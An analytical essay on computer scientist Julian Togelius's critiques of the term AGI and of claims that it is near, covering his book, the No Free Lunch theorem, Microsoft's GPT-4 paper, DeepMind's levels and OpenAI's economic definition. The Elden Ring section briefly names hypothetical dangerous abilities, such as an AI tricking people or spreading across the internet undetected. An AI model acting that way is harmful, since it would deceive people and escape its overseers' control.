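# Julian Togelius's responses to claims that artificial general intelligence is here or near

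## Togelius's background and his view of general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed term for AI that can do a very wide range of tasks. Many people use it to mean AI whose range matches or exceeds that of humans. Wang and Goertzel's *Introduction*, written from inside the AGI research field, describes work that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability, not limited to a narrow set of problems. The term has since spread well beyond specialists, and Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that its meaning has shifted as it spread.

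Julian Togelius, a computer scientist who works on AI and games, thinks people should stop using the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Togelius (2025), in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, argued that nobody can define AGI workably, and that anyone who builds an argument on the term should give readers a more precise one. He has made versions of this case since 2023, when Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. GPT-4 is a large language model, an AI system that is trained to predict text and can then answer questions, write code and carry out instructions.

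Togelius studied philosophy at Lund and evolutionary and adaptive systems at Sussex, then took a doctorate in computer science at Essex in 2007, according to NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school. He is a professor there and directs its Game Innovation Lab, where he works on AI that plays games and AI that designs them. In November 2026, he wrote in *Advice for young researchers* (Togelius, 2026) that he was moving to a new university. WASP (2026), a Swedish research programme, had already announced that he would join Chalmers University of Technology at the end of the year, with 80 million Swedish kronor supporting the recruitment. In December 2025, his homepage listed him as co-founder of modl.ai, which uses AI to test games; head of AI at Nof1, where he led research on financial markets; and a member of the AI council of Unity, which makes a game engine.

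### What the 2024 book means by AGI

Togelius set out his view of AGI in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a short book for general readers that MIT Press published in September 2024. According to Amore's (2025) review in the philosophy journal *Universa*, the book's working definition of AGI is software that does a wide variety of things, solves a wide variety of problems and is much more capable than present AI systems (p. 3). Togelius contrasts this with narrow AI, which does one thing or a few related things. After a chapter on rival definitions, he still declines to say what AGI "really" means and keeps using the term for systems far more generally capable than any that exist (p. 82).

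The phrase "than any that exist" sets a standard that moves as AI systems improve. In November 2026 Togelius wrote that AI agents (models that use tools and can take many steps towards a task without instruction at each step) had gone in two years from mediocre at coding and terrible at maths to "in some senses, superhuman at both". Someone who took the page 82 definition to refer to the systems that existed in 2024 could argue that AGI has arrived, though Togelius does not make this argument in the post. He complained that a definition pegged to the jobs of January 2025 made AGI too "ephemeral", and the same complaint applies to his own definition. However, he stipulates the book's definition so that he can proceed with the discussion, and never claims that it rescues the concept.

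He settles for so little because he thinks the word "intelligence" is a weak foundation for anything more. Most psychologists accept the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into about ten broad abilities. People who do well on one tend to do well on the others, and a statistical technique called factor analysis condenses that tendency into a single score called *g*, for general intelligence. Amore quotes page 41 of the book, where Togelius asks whether such a theory can be complete if it omits our ability to manage other people or our own bodies. Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences covers those abilities, but Amore reports that the book also criticises it, for lacking scientific rigour.

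This proves less about people than it may seem to. In an April 2023 post, *Is Elden Ring an existential risk to humanity?*, Togelius grants that psychologists can measure *g* with some reliability and that it correlates with life expectancy and performance in certain jobs. His objection is to applying *g* to machines. The correlations hold among humans, who have similar brains and roughly similar upbringings, and nothing guarantees that they hold in a machine. For example, software has been better than everyone at arithmetic for decades, but this hasn't made it good at anything else.

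Togelius also compares humans with animals to argue that human intelligence is not general. In the April 2023 post, he notes that some members of the crow family outdo us at remembering locations over long periods, and that chimpanzees outdo us at some short-term memory tasks. On page 51 of the book, as quoted by Amore, he writes that human intelligence would look to animals like "yet another idiosyncratic set of cognitive abilities". He concedes one large exception, our unmatched ability to express ourselves in compositional language. This concession is bigger than he makes it sound, because people use language to pass on skills that no individual evolved to have, including how to build machines that remember locations better than any crow. He offers a partial answer in the 2025 post, where he suggests that we feel general because we have arranged the world so that we mostly face problems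 we can handle, a process he calls civilization.

Chapter 5 of the book sets intelligence aside and tries treating "AGI" as a single term with its own meaning. Amore's summary gives several possible definitions. Some people mean a system that can do many tasks without further training, while others mean one that can learn any task. It might think like a person or very differently, need a body or not, and consist of one agent or a society of them. Togelius adds a more mundane definition on page 79, a bundle of "intelligence services" similar to an office software suite that could do basically anything a suitably trained person could do remotely. The 2025 post adds the physicist David Deutsch's view that a true AGI must create explanatory knowledge and be capable of disobedience. A software suite that did all remote office work would meet the page 79 definition but not Deutsch's, so two people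 could agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

Some academics think the term "general intelligence" can be saved. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) propose a clarified notion of general intelligence and conclude that current systems meet it "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Togelius's argument implies that a reader who knew their standards would learn nothing more from the label, though it does not show that the standards are bad.

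### Whether intelligence is the kind of thing one can have more of

In an August 2023 post, *Analogies for thinking about intelligence as a quantity*, Togelius asked what sort of quantity intelligence could be. People readily rank intelligence without defining it, and some arguments about AI depend on that ranking. The best known concerns an intelligence explosion, a hypothesised rapid acceleration in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. This argument seems to require intelligence to be a quantity with no upper limit.

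Togelius compares intelligence to several other properties. It might resemble mass, which can take any positive value and means the same thing for every object. He doubts this because nobody has found an equally clean definition of intelligence. IQ cannot serve as one because the tests have a top score, so nobody can get 500. Intelligence might instead be like a computer's speed in instructions per second, where the same number means different things on different machines. It might also be like speed over the ground, which has a direction. Someone travelling north is not travelling south, so perhaps getting better at some kinds of thinking means getting worse at others. Intelligence might have several dimensions that vary independently, each with a maximum, as colour does. Or its dimensions might be unbounded and multiply into one number, as those of volume do, an idea he finds neat but sees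 no evidence for. Finally, he compares intelligence to funniness. People can roughly rank jokes, though taste and culture affect the order, and if the best joke you ever heard is a 10, it is hard to imagine what a 100 would be.

He does not choose among these, and cheerfully admits that he is confused. He claims only that a single unbounded scale, the same for every organism and machine, is one option among several, and that people who argue as if it were the obvious one have not justified that assumption.

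That seems right, and it weakens any argument that moves from "smarter than us" to "able to do whatever it likes". It does much less to weaken a narrower version of the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems become good at AI research in particular and each generation speeds up work on the next. This requires improvement in one cluster of skills, not a universal scale of intelligence. Togelius can hardly object to that restatement, since he demanded one in the April 2023 post when he asked which systems can improve themselves, how, and by how much.

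Philosophers have since reached a similar position about uneven abilities. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* proposes a "nonlinear" model in which an excellent IQ test score does not justify assuming broad abilities elsewhere. But the model also holds that odd mistakes do not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, so the paper keeps the concept that Togelius wants to abandon.

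### The No Free Lunch theorem

In the 2025 post, Togelius also writes that if AGI means a system that can solve every possible problem within a fixed time, the No Free Lunch theorem makes it impossible. The name covers a family of results. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) traces their first appearance in print to papers that David Wolpert published in the mid-1990s. Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives a version in which all search or learning methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem is equally likely.

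An example with two boxes shows why. Box A and box B each hold a 0 or a 1, so there are four possible worlds. The task is to find a 1, with time to open only one box.

| A, B | Open A first | Open B first | Even chances | Uneven chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | fails | fails | 25% | 20% |
| 0, 1 | fails | succeeds | 25% | 20% |
| 1, 0 | succeeds | fails | 25% | 40% |
| 1, 1 | succeeds | succeeds | 25% | 20% |

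If the four worlds are equally likely, each choice succeeds in two of them, so neither is better. Neither choice finds the 1 in every world that contains one. This is a small example of the impossibility Togelius describes. It depends on his condition of a fixed time, because with time to open both boxes, either order would find a 1 wherever there was one.

If the world with a 1 in A and a 0 in B is twice as likely as each of the others, the order matters, because opening A first succeeds 60% of the time (40 + 20) and opening B first succeeds only 40% of the time (20 + 20). Wolpert's general rule has the same form. It multiplies how well a method does on each problem by the probability of that problem, then adds up the results. A method therefore does well overall when it does well on the more probable problems.

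However, uneven chances do not always help. If the extra weight goes on the world with a 1 in both boxes, each choice succeeds 60% of the time. The gap between the two choices is always the probability of (1, 0) minus the probability of (0, 1), so if those are equal there is still no free lunch. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, mention the general result that every method performs equally well under some uneven but suitably symmetric distributions. So anyone who replies to Togelius that "the real world is not uniform" also has to say how it is uneven.

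Lattimore and Hutter try to say how, and theirs is the best reply to his use of the theorem. They say people often cite it to show that no general-purpose algorithm exists, and that the flaw is its assumption that all problems are equally likely. Under that assumption, we could learn nothing from the past. After a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one. They propose giving more weight to simple problems, and they measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the answers. A very short program can produce a million 1s, but a record of a million coin tosses probably needs a program about as long as the record itself. With this weighting, they prove that some method is better than guessing at sorting things into two classes. They call that result "extremely weak", and no computer can calculate their measure of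 simplicity exactly.

Wolpert replies that work of this kind assumes a particular distribution of problems and then finds, unsurprisingly, that some methods suit it. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) applies this objection to AGI and argues, much as Togelius does, that any claim of general learning presupposes some structured set of tasks, and that once somebody fixes the set, the claim is no longer universal. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) adds that a theory of why learning works has to argue for its starting assumptions, which become harder to defend as the problems become more general.

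The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about the word "general". The theorem counts against a method that is best at every possible problem. It has little bearing on the structured problems people care about, which are a small fraction of the possible ones and are what most AGI forecasters have in mind. The theorem also applies to humans, the usual standard for general intelligence. Togelius seems to know this. In the same paragraph he doubts whether a space of every possible problem would be relevant to human concerns at all, and in the next he turns to systems that are good at "roughly the kind of thinking we are good at". He objects that nobody has settled whether such thinking includes falling in love, tying shoelaces or making a carbonara. That objection does not depend on the theorem, which rules out only the most extreme meaning of AGI, so his case against the ordinary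 meanings has to rest on the problem of definition.

### More general, without being fully general

Togelius has pursued greater generality in his own research for some twenty years, and he is not sceptical of progress in AI. In July 2022, in a *Brief statement of research vision* that he wrote late one evening and did not edit, he said his objective was "more general artificial intelligence". He did not think truly general intelligence could exist, defining it as the ability to solve any solvable task. He planned to train many different agents in game-like virtual worlds that keep generating new rules and challenges suited to what the agents can already do, with human players supplying ideas where the process gets stuck. He thought that the tasks and environments researchers gave their agents were holding the agents back far more than the learning algorithms were. Chapter 8 of the book presents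 this approach, which it calls open-ended learning, as one of the two most promising routes to AGI, along with the self-supervised training behind large language models.

It is consistent to want more of something that has no maximum. However, the statement leaves out a difficulty in judging which of two systems is more general. If one does everything the other does and more, it is clearly more general. If each does things the other cannot, somebody has to decide which tasks count and for how much, which restarts the argument about definitions on a smaller scale.

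Togelius has revised his view of particular abilities as the systems changed. Amore reports that the book lists weak reasoning and mathematics among the drawbacks of large language models, a judgement Togelius reverses in the November 2026 post. He also writes there that an agent can now turn a research idea into a finished paper, typically solid, rather boring and badly written, of a kind that used to be a respectable first publication for a doctoral student.

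In the spring, he still held that games were the exception. According to the abstract of his April 2026 talk, Chalmers' *Playing Smart* (2026), AI is "still far from" models that can play games they have not seen before. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to measure and compare AI systems), tests a similar ability by putting agents into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. By September, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on it in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. These environments are not commercial video games, so the scores do not settle whether AI can play unfamiliar games in general, but "still far from" already looks too strong.

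## Microsoft's 2023 paper on GPT-4, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft released "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 155-page paper on their experiments with GPT-4. They tested an early version while the model was still in development, according to Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers*. The Decoder, a news site, reported that the team already found it significantly better than ChatGPT or Google's PaLM.

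According to The Decoder, Bubeck and colleagues defined AGI as a human-level system and described GPT-4 as only a first step towards increasingly general systems. Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023) quoted a similar phrase, "a significant step towards AGI". So the team did not claim that GPT-4 had met their own definition, though they did write that its intelligence "signals a true paradigm shift in the field of computer science and beyond".

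The paper's evidence was the range of things GPT-4 could do. Axios quoted its claim that the model solved "novel and difficult tasks that span mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law, psychology" and more. In one test, the researchers asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. WinBuzzer (2023) reported that they found the answer ingenious and wondered whether they were seeing a new kind of intelligence. An odd puzzle like this is useful because it is less likely than a standard exam to have appeared in the model's training text. But one good answer doesn't show how often the model would succeed with other objects.

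WinBuzzer reported that critics thought the Microsoft team was overreaching. Some researchers disliked the word "intelligence" altogether. Columbia Engineering quoted Noah Smith, a professor at the University of Washington, who felt that people who use it are "too easily taking a notion about humans and transferring it over to machines".

That is close to Togelius's view, but he seems never to have replied to the paper by name. The nearest thing to a reply is a sentence in *Large Language Models and Games* (Gallotta, Todd et al., 2024), which he wrote with six others. It cites the Microsoft paper as the enthusiastic end of informed opinion about what language models might eventually do, and two papers, one of them called "ChatGPT is bullshit", as the pessimistic end. Togelius and his co-authors place themselves "somewhere in-between" and give no argument against the Microsoft paper.

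GPT-4 itself impressed Togelius. Togelius and Yannakakis (2023) called it "shockingly capable and shockingly closed-sourced" in *Choose Your Weapon*, an advice article for university researchers who cannot match the budgets of AI companies. Their citation for GPT-4 leads to Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up", presumably a joke about how little OpenAI had published. The secrecy matters for the Microsoft paper too, because without seeing the training data, outsiders could not easily check whether a "novel" task was new to the model.

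### The Elden Ring post

Togelius published his Elden Ring post on 3 April 2023. The next day he described it on X as "a comment on the superintelligence/x-risk debate" (Togelius, 2023), the debate about whether AI smarter than people might wipe us out. He thought the progress of models such as GPT-4 had revived that debate. The post does not mention the Microsoft paper, but it contains his fullest argument from that spring against reasoning from the word "intelligence".

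Togelius asks why people should worry about some distant relative of GPT-4 when nobody thinks the violent video game Elden Ring will kill everyone. The game takes up about 50 gigabytes, and nobody entirely understands how it works. It can read and write to the player's hard drive and communicate over the internet, and many of its characters would willingly kill everyone.

One answer is that GPT-4 is AI and Elden Ring is not. Togelius replies that "AI" is the name of a research field, and that people use the name because of a 1956 workshop and because it is good publicity. GPT-4, the image generator Stable Diffusion and the Go-playing program AlphaGo have little in common beyond gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts a system's numbers to reduce its errors. Calling a system "AI" therefore gives almost no information about what it can do.

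Another answer is that future systems will be intelligent, or generally intelligent. Togelius objects that people use this word to move from one ability to another without noticing. For example, they may see that a system can write a good essay, think that the ability to spread across the internet undetected could be dangerous, and call both abilities "intelligence". Evidence for the first ability is not evidence for the second, but this is hard to see when both have the same name. He adds that in the 1950s people called basic symbol manipulation intelligence, and some feared that computers would take over because they could do it, whereas nobody now fears a program like Excel.

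Togelius concludes that anyone who predicts disaster has to name the abilities involved, such as tricking people into doing what a system wants, or wanting anything at all. He found such abilities "almost completely lacking" in the AI systems of the day. A language model could train on its own output, but it was unclear how much that would improve it. Computer viruses had already been altering themselves for years to avoid detection.

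His demand for named abilities is fair. His search for them is less convincing, because he was describing the software of April 2023, and he concedes in the same post that the worry is about future systems. His comparison with Elden Ring also omits that companies were working hard to make language models more capable in general, while nobody was trying to make the game more persuasive.

Togelius still ends by calling language models like GPT-4 "quite amazing", and he expects them to affect most of us in many ways. He wants people to talk more about impersonation, hidden biases and "widespread machine bullshitting", which he thinks predictions of doom are crowding out.

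### Strengths and limits of language models

Togelius explains in his 2024 book that a system trained to predict text is useful for so much else because "many tasks can be rephrased as text completion" (p. 190, quoted in Amore). For example, a model translates a word when it completes the sentence "The French word for cheese is". This would help explain how GPT-4 could do well in so many of the fields Microsoft tested without anyone having built a general faculty into it.

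The book lists several drawbacks besides the weak reasoning and mathematics, including unreliability and biases that models pick up from their training text. Togelius also notes that nobody really knows how a model forms its internal representation of what it has learned. He suggests a possible remedy, which is to train models to use more suitable tools for particular tasks, such as a calculator for arithmetic. AI agents now use such tools routinely.

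In September 2023, he had described another limit in a short prose piece written in the voice of a language model. The speaker "can only think forward, never backward". It must always produce a probable next word and cannot edit what it has already written, so each word restricts what can follow.

### Applying the argument to the Microsoft paper

Togelius has not applied the argument of his Elden Ring post to the Microsoft paper. If someone else did, his point about the word "AI" would hardly matter, because Bubeck and colleagues tested one particular model. They were also fairly specific about abilities, since coding and law are recognisable fields and stacking eggs is a concrete task.

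The word "general" is a problem because it suggests something about tasks that nobody tested, which the test results don't cover. Togelius's point about *g* applies here, since abilities that go together in people may not go together in GPT-4. This objection doesn't undermine the test results themselves. It also doesn't undermine the claim that GPT-4 was more general than earlier models, if it could do what they did and more.

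Researchers can test whether abilities go together in language models, and Togelius later helped gather relevant evidence. In *GameTraversalBenchmark*, Nasir, James and Togelius (2024) tested whether models could plan a route through a game world. They presented 150 maps as grids of characters, a format that rarely appears in training data. Using an unfamiliar format guards against the objection, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) attributes to the AI researcher François Chollet, that enough training data can produce skill at a test without any general ability to reason.

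For each target on a map, the model had to write out its whole sequence of moves before seeing where they led. It gained 200 points for landing on the target and 100 for landing one tile away, and lost 100 for finishing eight or more tiles away. It also lost a point for every move, so a perfect ten-move route scored 190. The researchers rescaled the totals so that the best possible score was 100%.

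GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, scored 44.97%, the highest of the ordinary language models, and landed exactly on the target about 19% of the time. A program that chose its moves at random, but based the number of moves on the distance to the target, scored 18.02%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 14.34%. The researchers also ran o1, an OpenAI model that works through a private chain of reasoning before it answers, which loosens the limit in Togelius's prose piece. It scored 67.84% in a single run, which they compared with the 52.07% that GPT-4-Turbo scored with a second try at each target.

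These scores are out of date and cover only pathfinding on static maps, but they show why Togelius prefers specific claims. GPT-4 reached the right tile about one time in five, so neither "GPT-4 can plan" nor "GPT-4 can't plan" describes it well.

The experiment also gives his opponents some support. Nasir and colleagues point out that the models that did best on the maps were also among the best at understanding language and writing code. This may be only because better-funded models improve at many things at once, and comparing models does not show how good any one of them will be at a new task. Still, Bubeck and colleagues had some basis for expecting a model that was strong in many fields to be strong in others.

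### Grading generality in "Levels of AGI"

The best reply to Togelius is to accept that "general" is too vague and try to grade generality. "Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), proposed two scales. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was one of its eight authors.

The performance scale compares a system with people who have the relevant skill, so it would compare a system's English writing with that of literate, fluent adults. The generality scale has only two values, narrow (a clearly limited task or set of tasks) and general (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills). The table shows the levels with some of Morris and colleagues' examples.

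| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | People doing online tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or a little better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
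| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023, they judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so they rated the chatbots "Emerging AGI" overall. "Sparks of AGI" fits quite naturally into that first level, and sounds much less dramatic when described that way.

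However, a rating needs a list of tasks and a pass mark, and Morris and colleagues openly leave both undecided. A system might be Competent at six tasks out of ten and Emerging at the other four. It is Competent at most of them, so it counts as Competent AGI. But they also expect the eventual pass mark to be "a very high percentage" of tasks, which would leave the system at Emerging. If somebody then adds ten more tasks that it does badly, the same system is Competent at only six out of 20 and fails both standards.

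The scheme also grades generality less finely than performance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer five levels of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such scales, explains that they objected to treating generality as either narrow or general, and that their levels depend on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. At their fourth level, an agent succeeds in the majority of human cognitive domains, which still requires someone to decide what counts as a domain.

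*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on "Levels of AGI", proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. It also concedes that existing measures miss part of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

### Togelius's disagreement with Legg

In January 2025, Togelius praised "Levels of AGI" as the work of people who bother to be precise. He called Legg the originator of the term "AGI", but Legg's own paper traces it to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. The paper credits Legg and Ben Goertzel with popularising the term. Togelius wrote that Legg happily admits that AGI is very hard to define and may be better seen as a spectrum or an aspiration. He thinks such an admission is "a good reason to stop using the term".

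*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal*, a 2025 paper by other researchers, urges research communities to give up AGI as the aim of their work. That request is related to, but different from, asking them to drop the word, since a laboratory could do that and still pursue AGI.

Being hard to define is a weak reason by itself to give up a term. Biologists have never settled on one definition of a species, and they still find the word useful. A better argument for Togelius is that Morris and colleagues recommend publishing the mix of levels a model reaches on different tasks, and anyone who has that profile doesn't need the overall grade.

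But careful descriptions can mislead people too. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who has called the term "AGI" almost useless, suggests that people who mean something very advanced should just describe it, for example as "AI that’s far more capable than what we have today". Togelius's book uses nearly the same working definition. Toner also quotes a warning from Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI progress, that phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" make "people’s eyes glaze over" and that different people interpret them in massively different ways, the same fault Togelius finds with "AGI".

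Any profile is also limited to the abilities somebody thought to test. Morris and colleagues point out that nobody could list every task a sufficiently general system might do, so they want a benchmark to which testers keep adding new tasks. If a model keeps passing tasks that its developers never saw, people have grounds to expect it to pass the next one, and "general" is a reasonable word for what they expect. A list of named abilities leaves this out. Togelius could fairly ask which kinds of new task the model is expected to pass, since it might pass unfamiliar law questions and fail unfamiliar mazes. A good answer would be as specific as he wants, and it would still be a claim about how general the model is.

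## OpenAI's definition of AGI and Sam Altman's January 2025 forecast

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the company's newer statement of principles emphasizes AGI less and the present more, but in 2026 OpenAI still described its mission in almost the same words as the charter.

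Both a promise in OpenAI's charter and the company's deal with Microsoft depended on what counted as AGI. The charter says that if a safety-conscious project with suitable values comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which nobody can estimate without knowing what would count as success. In January 2025, TIME reported that Microsoft, which had invested over $13 billion in OpenAI, would lose access to OpenAI's models once OpenAI achieved AGI. The companies' unpublished agreement reportedly used a different test from the charter's, a system capable of generating $100 billion in profit for OpenAI's earliest investors. The two tests could easily give different results. A hugely popular chatbot might earn $100 billion while doing a small part of the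 world's work, and a system that outperformed people at most work might earn much less if competitors sold equally good ones.

### Altman's forecast

In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Reflections*, a post on his personal blog, that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He thought the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". OpenAI was also beginning to aim beyond AGI at superintelligence, which he thought could speed up scientific discovery far past what people could manage alone.

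In an interview at about the same time, Altman told Bloomberg that somebody would probably develop AGI during Donald Trump's term as president, but also that AGI had become "a very sloppy term", TIME reported. According to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, a news report on the interview, OpenAI had five levels for describing progress, and Altman remarked that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI". He hoped the levels would give people something more specific to discuss than whether a system was AGI.

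Rumours then spread on X that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI. On 20 January, Altman replied that the company had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*). Togelius published his post three days later. An interviewer had recently asked him why people like Altman predict AGI soon and superintelligence after it, and he had answered that people should stop using the term AGI.

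### The economic definition at its strongest

Togelius improves the definition before criticizing it. In his version, AGI would be an AI system that could do a large majority of economically important tasks, say 90%, excluding those that require handling the physical world. It would need very little instruction, perhaps one prompt or example, and would produce results about as good as an average human professional's, quickly and cheaply enough to compete with one. He calls this the "economic definition" of AGI, a name that also suits other definitions based on doing most economically valuable work as well as people do.

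OpenAI's definition requires a system to outperform people at "most" work, which could mean 51%, and its wording doesn't exclude plumbing or nursing. Togelius sets the threshold at 90%, but he only requires results that are competitive with people's and doesn't require a robot. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other.

Togelius still finds the improved version "irredeemably broken", because which tasks matter depends on the economy and technology of the day. He had made the core of this argument in a post on 26 September 2024, two days after his book came out. There he quoted OpenAI's phrase "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" without naming the company.

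Machines have taken over the work of monks who copied books by hand, typesetters who laid out pages, and people who checked spelling for a living. If the list of tasks changes as the economy does and we take the definition literally, Togelius writes, we have reached AGI several times already. This is hard to accept as it stands, because the printing press did one job, not 90% of them, and most of the work that machines took over in the past was physical, which his own version excludes. The claim works only if all the technology of a period counts as one system.

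Togelius makes the argument better in his 2024 post, where he says that once a machine does some kind of work, that work "will simply cease to be so economically valuable", and people move on to something else. A system that met the definition could therefore stop meeting it without getting any worse. He also imagines someone taking a language model, a computer and a large battery to the distant past. The model would be of limited use there, because it can't milk cows or harvest wheat, and a poor economy can support only a few advisers.

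Someone could instead limit the list to the tasks that were valuable in January 2025. Togelius grants that this "sounds like a viable definition of something", but objects that AGI would then mean something else the next year. This seems to be his weakest objection. A dated list keeps its meaning, though it becomes less relevant over time. Statisticians have the same problem when they measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods, so they update the basket from time to time.

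Finally, the list might include all the work that people will ever find valuable. Togelius replies that we don't know what that work will be. Jesus may have been a capable carpenter, he writes, but could not have known that we would need software engineering or that humans could do it. We would have to wait for decades of social change to learn whether a system was good enough, so he calls the definition untestable. Nobody could confirm that a system met the definition, but people could collect evidence against that claim by checking whether an old system can do each new kind of work as it appears. Repeated failures would be a good reason to reject the claim.

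### A worked example

Togelius gives no numbers for the changing list, but an example with invented numbers shows what must happen for his argument to hold. Suppose an economy consists of 100 tasks, each worth 1, and a system can do 90 of them. Because the system does them cheaply, the value of each falls to 0.1, while the other ten tasks keep their value. People spend the savings on new kinds of work, worth 81 in total.

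| Work | Value before | Value after | System's part if it can do a third of the new work | System's part if it can do 95% of the new work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 90 tasks the system can do | 90 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| The 10 tasks it can't do | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| New work | 0 | 81 | 27 | 77 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 36 | 86 |

If the system can do a third of the new work, its share of the economy falls from 90% to 36%, although its abilities have not changed. If it can do 95% of the new work, its share is about 86%.

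If the system also does this work better than people do, then by OpenAI's standard of "most" work it would stop being AGI in the first case and remain AGI in the second. By Togelius's standard of 90%, it would stop being AGI in both. The ten tasks it could never do still make up a tenth of the total, so it would have to do all the new work to get back to 90%. A strict threshold therefore makes it easier for a system to stop counting as AGI, but the large drop in the first case depends on people continuing to find work that machines can't do.

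### Whether machines can do the new work too

Togelius argues from history. In the 2024 post, he imagines telling someone a thousand years ago that very few people would farm and that many would instead be management consultants, rheumatologists or software developers. In 2025, he added that unemployment, smoothed over a few decades, has stayed roughly constant for as long as anyone has been able to estimate it. He thinks this is because people keep discovering new needs. In 2024, he had also dismissed as "preposterous" the idea that a machine could outdo people at jobs they invented because of that machine.

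The history doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Steady unemployment shows that people found paid work, not that machines couldn't have done it better. Economists use the idea of comparative advantage to explain why people can keep such work. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still leave the typing to him, because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. If computing power is scarce, people might likewise keep jobs that AI would do better, so everyone could have a job even if AI satisfied OpenAI's definition. In issue 464 of the AI newsletter *Import AI*, Clark (2026) similarly frames the economic question as the expansion of AI capability against the expansion of human comparative advantage.

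Altman, too, expects human ability to remain valued, though not "raw, intellectual horsepower", as Dyos (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says the kid he’s expecting soon will never be smarter*. Togelius's history is therefore a weak answer to Altman, who could accept all of it and still expect AI to outperform people at most of the work they do now.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) challenge the history more directly in *Remote Labor Index*, pointing out that earlier machines were narrow. The electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living, but it could not do the other jobs those people then learned. Developers are building AI to automate human intelligence itself, and Mazeika and colleagues expect that an AI able to do all current remote work would probably have many of the general skills that let people take up new work.

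This is a good reason not to extrapolate from the printing press. However, they add the condition that the AI must do current work "without overfitting", meaning that it has not merely learned the peculiarities of the tasks on which people trained or tested it. A new occupation has no past examples for a model to learn from, at least at first. People new to the occupation also lack examples, but they can often manage with a few weeks' experience. If a system can do a third of the new work when that work appears and 95% a year later, Togelius is right only about the first year. His argument continues to hold only if people invent new work faster than machines learn it, and occupations that took generations to develop provide little evidence about whether they will.

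### The Remote Labor Index as a frozen list

Researchers can test AI on a fixed list of jobs, but not yet on the jobs of 2050. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a benchmark of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Most come from professionals on the platform Upwork. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

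Each project has a brief, a set of input files and a professional's finished work. An AI agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three human evaluators compare the two and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Some failures were basic, such as empty files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of that rise may come from a better set-up, since the testers gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their work. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November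 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, it scored 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for its predecessor and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

This is large progress in 13 months, and it could be measured only because the list stayed the same. The result is still well short of the 90% in Togelius's definition, and the list is narrower than his. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to clients, such as tutoring, and work in teams, such as project management. They also count every project equally in the automation rate, though under an economic definition more valuable projects should presumably count for more. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but they were worth only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%.

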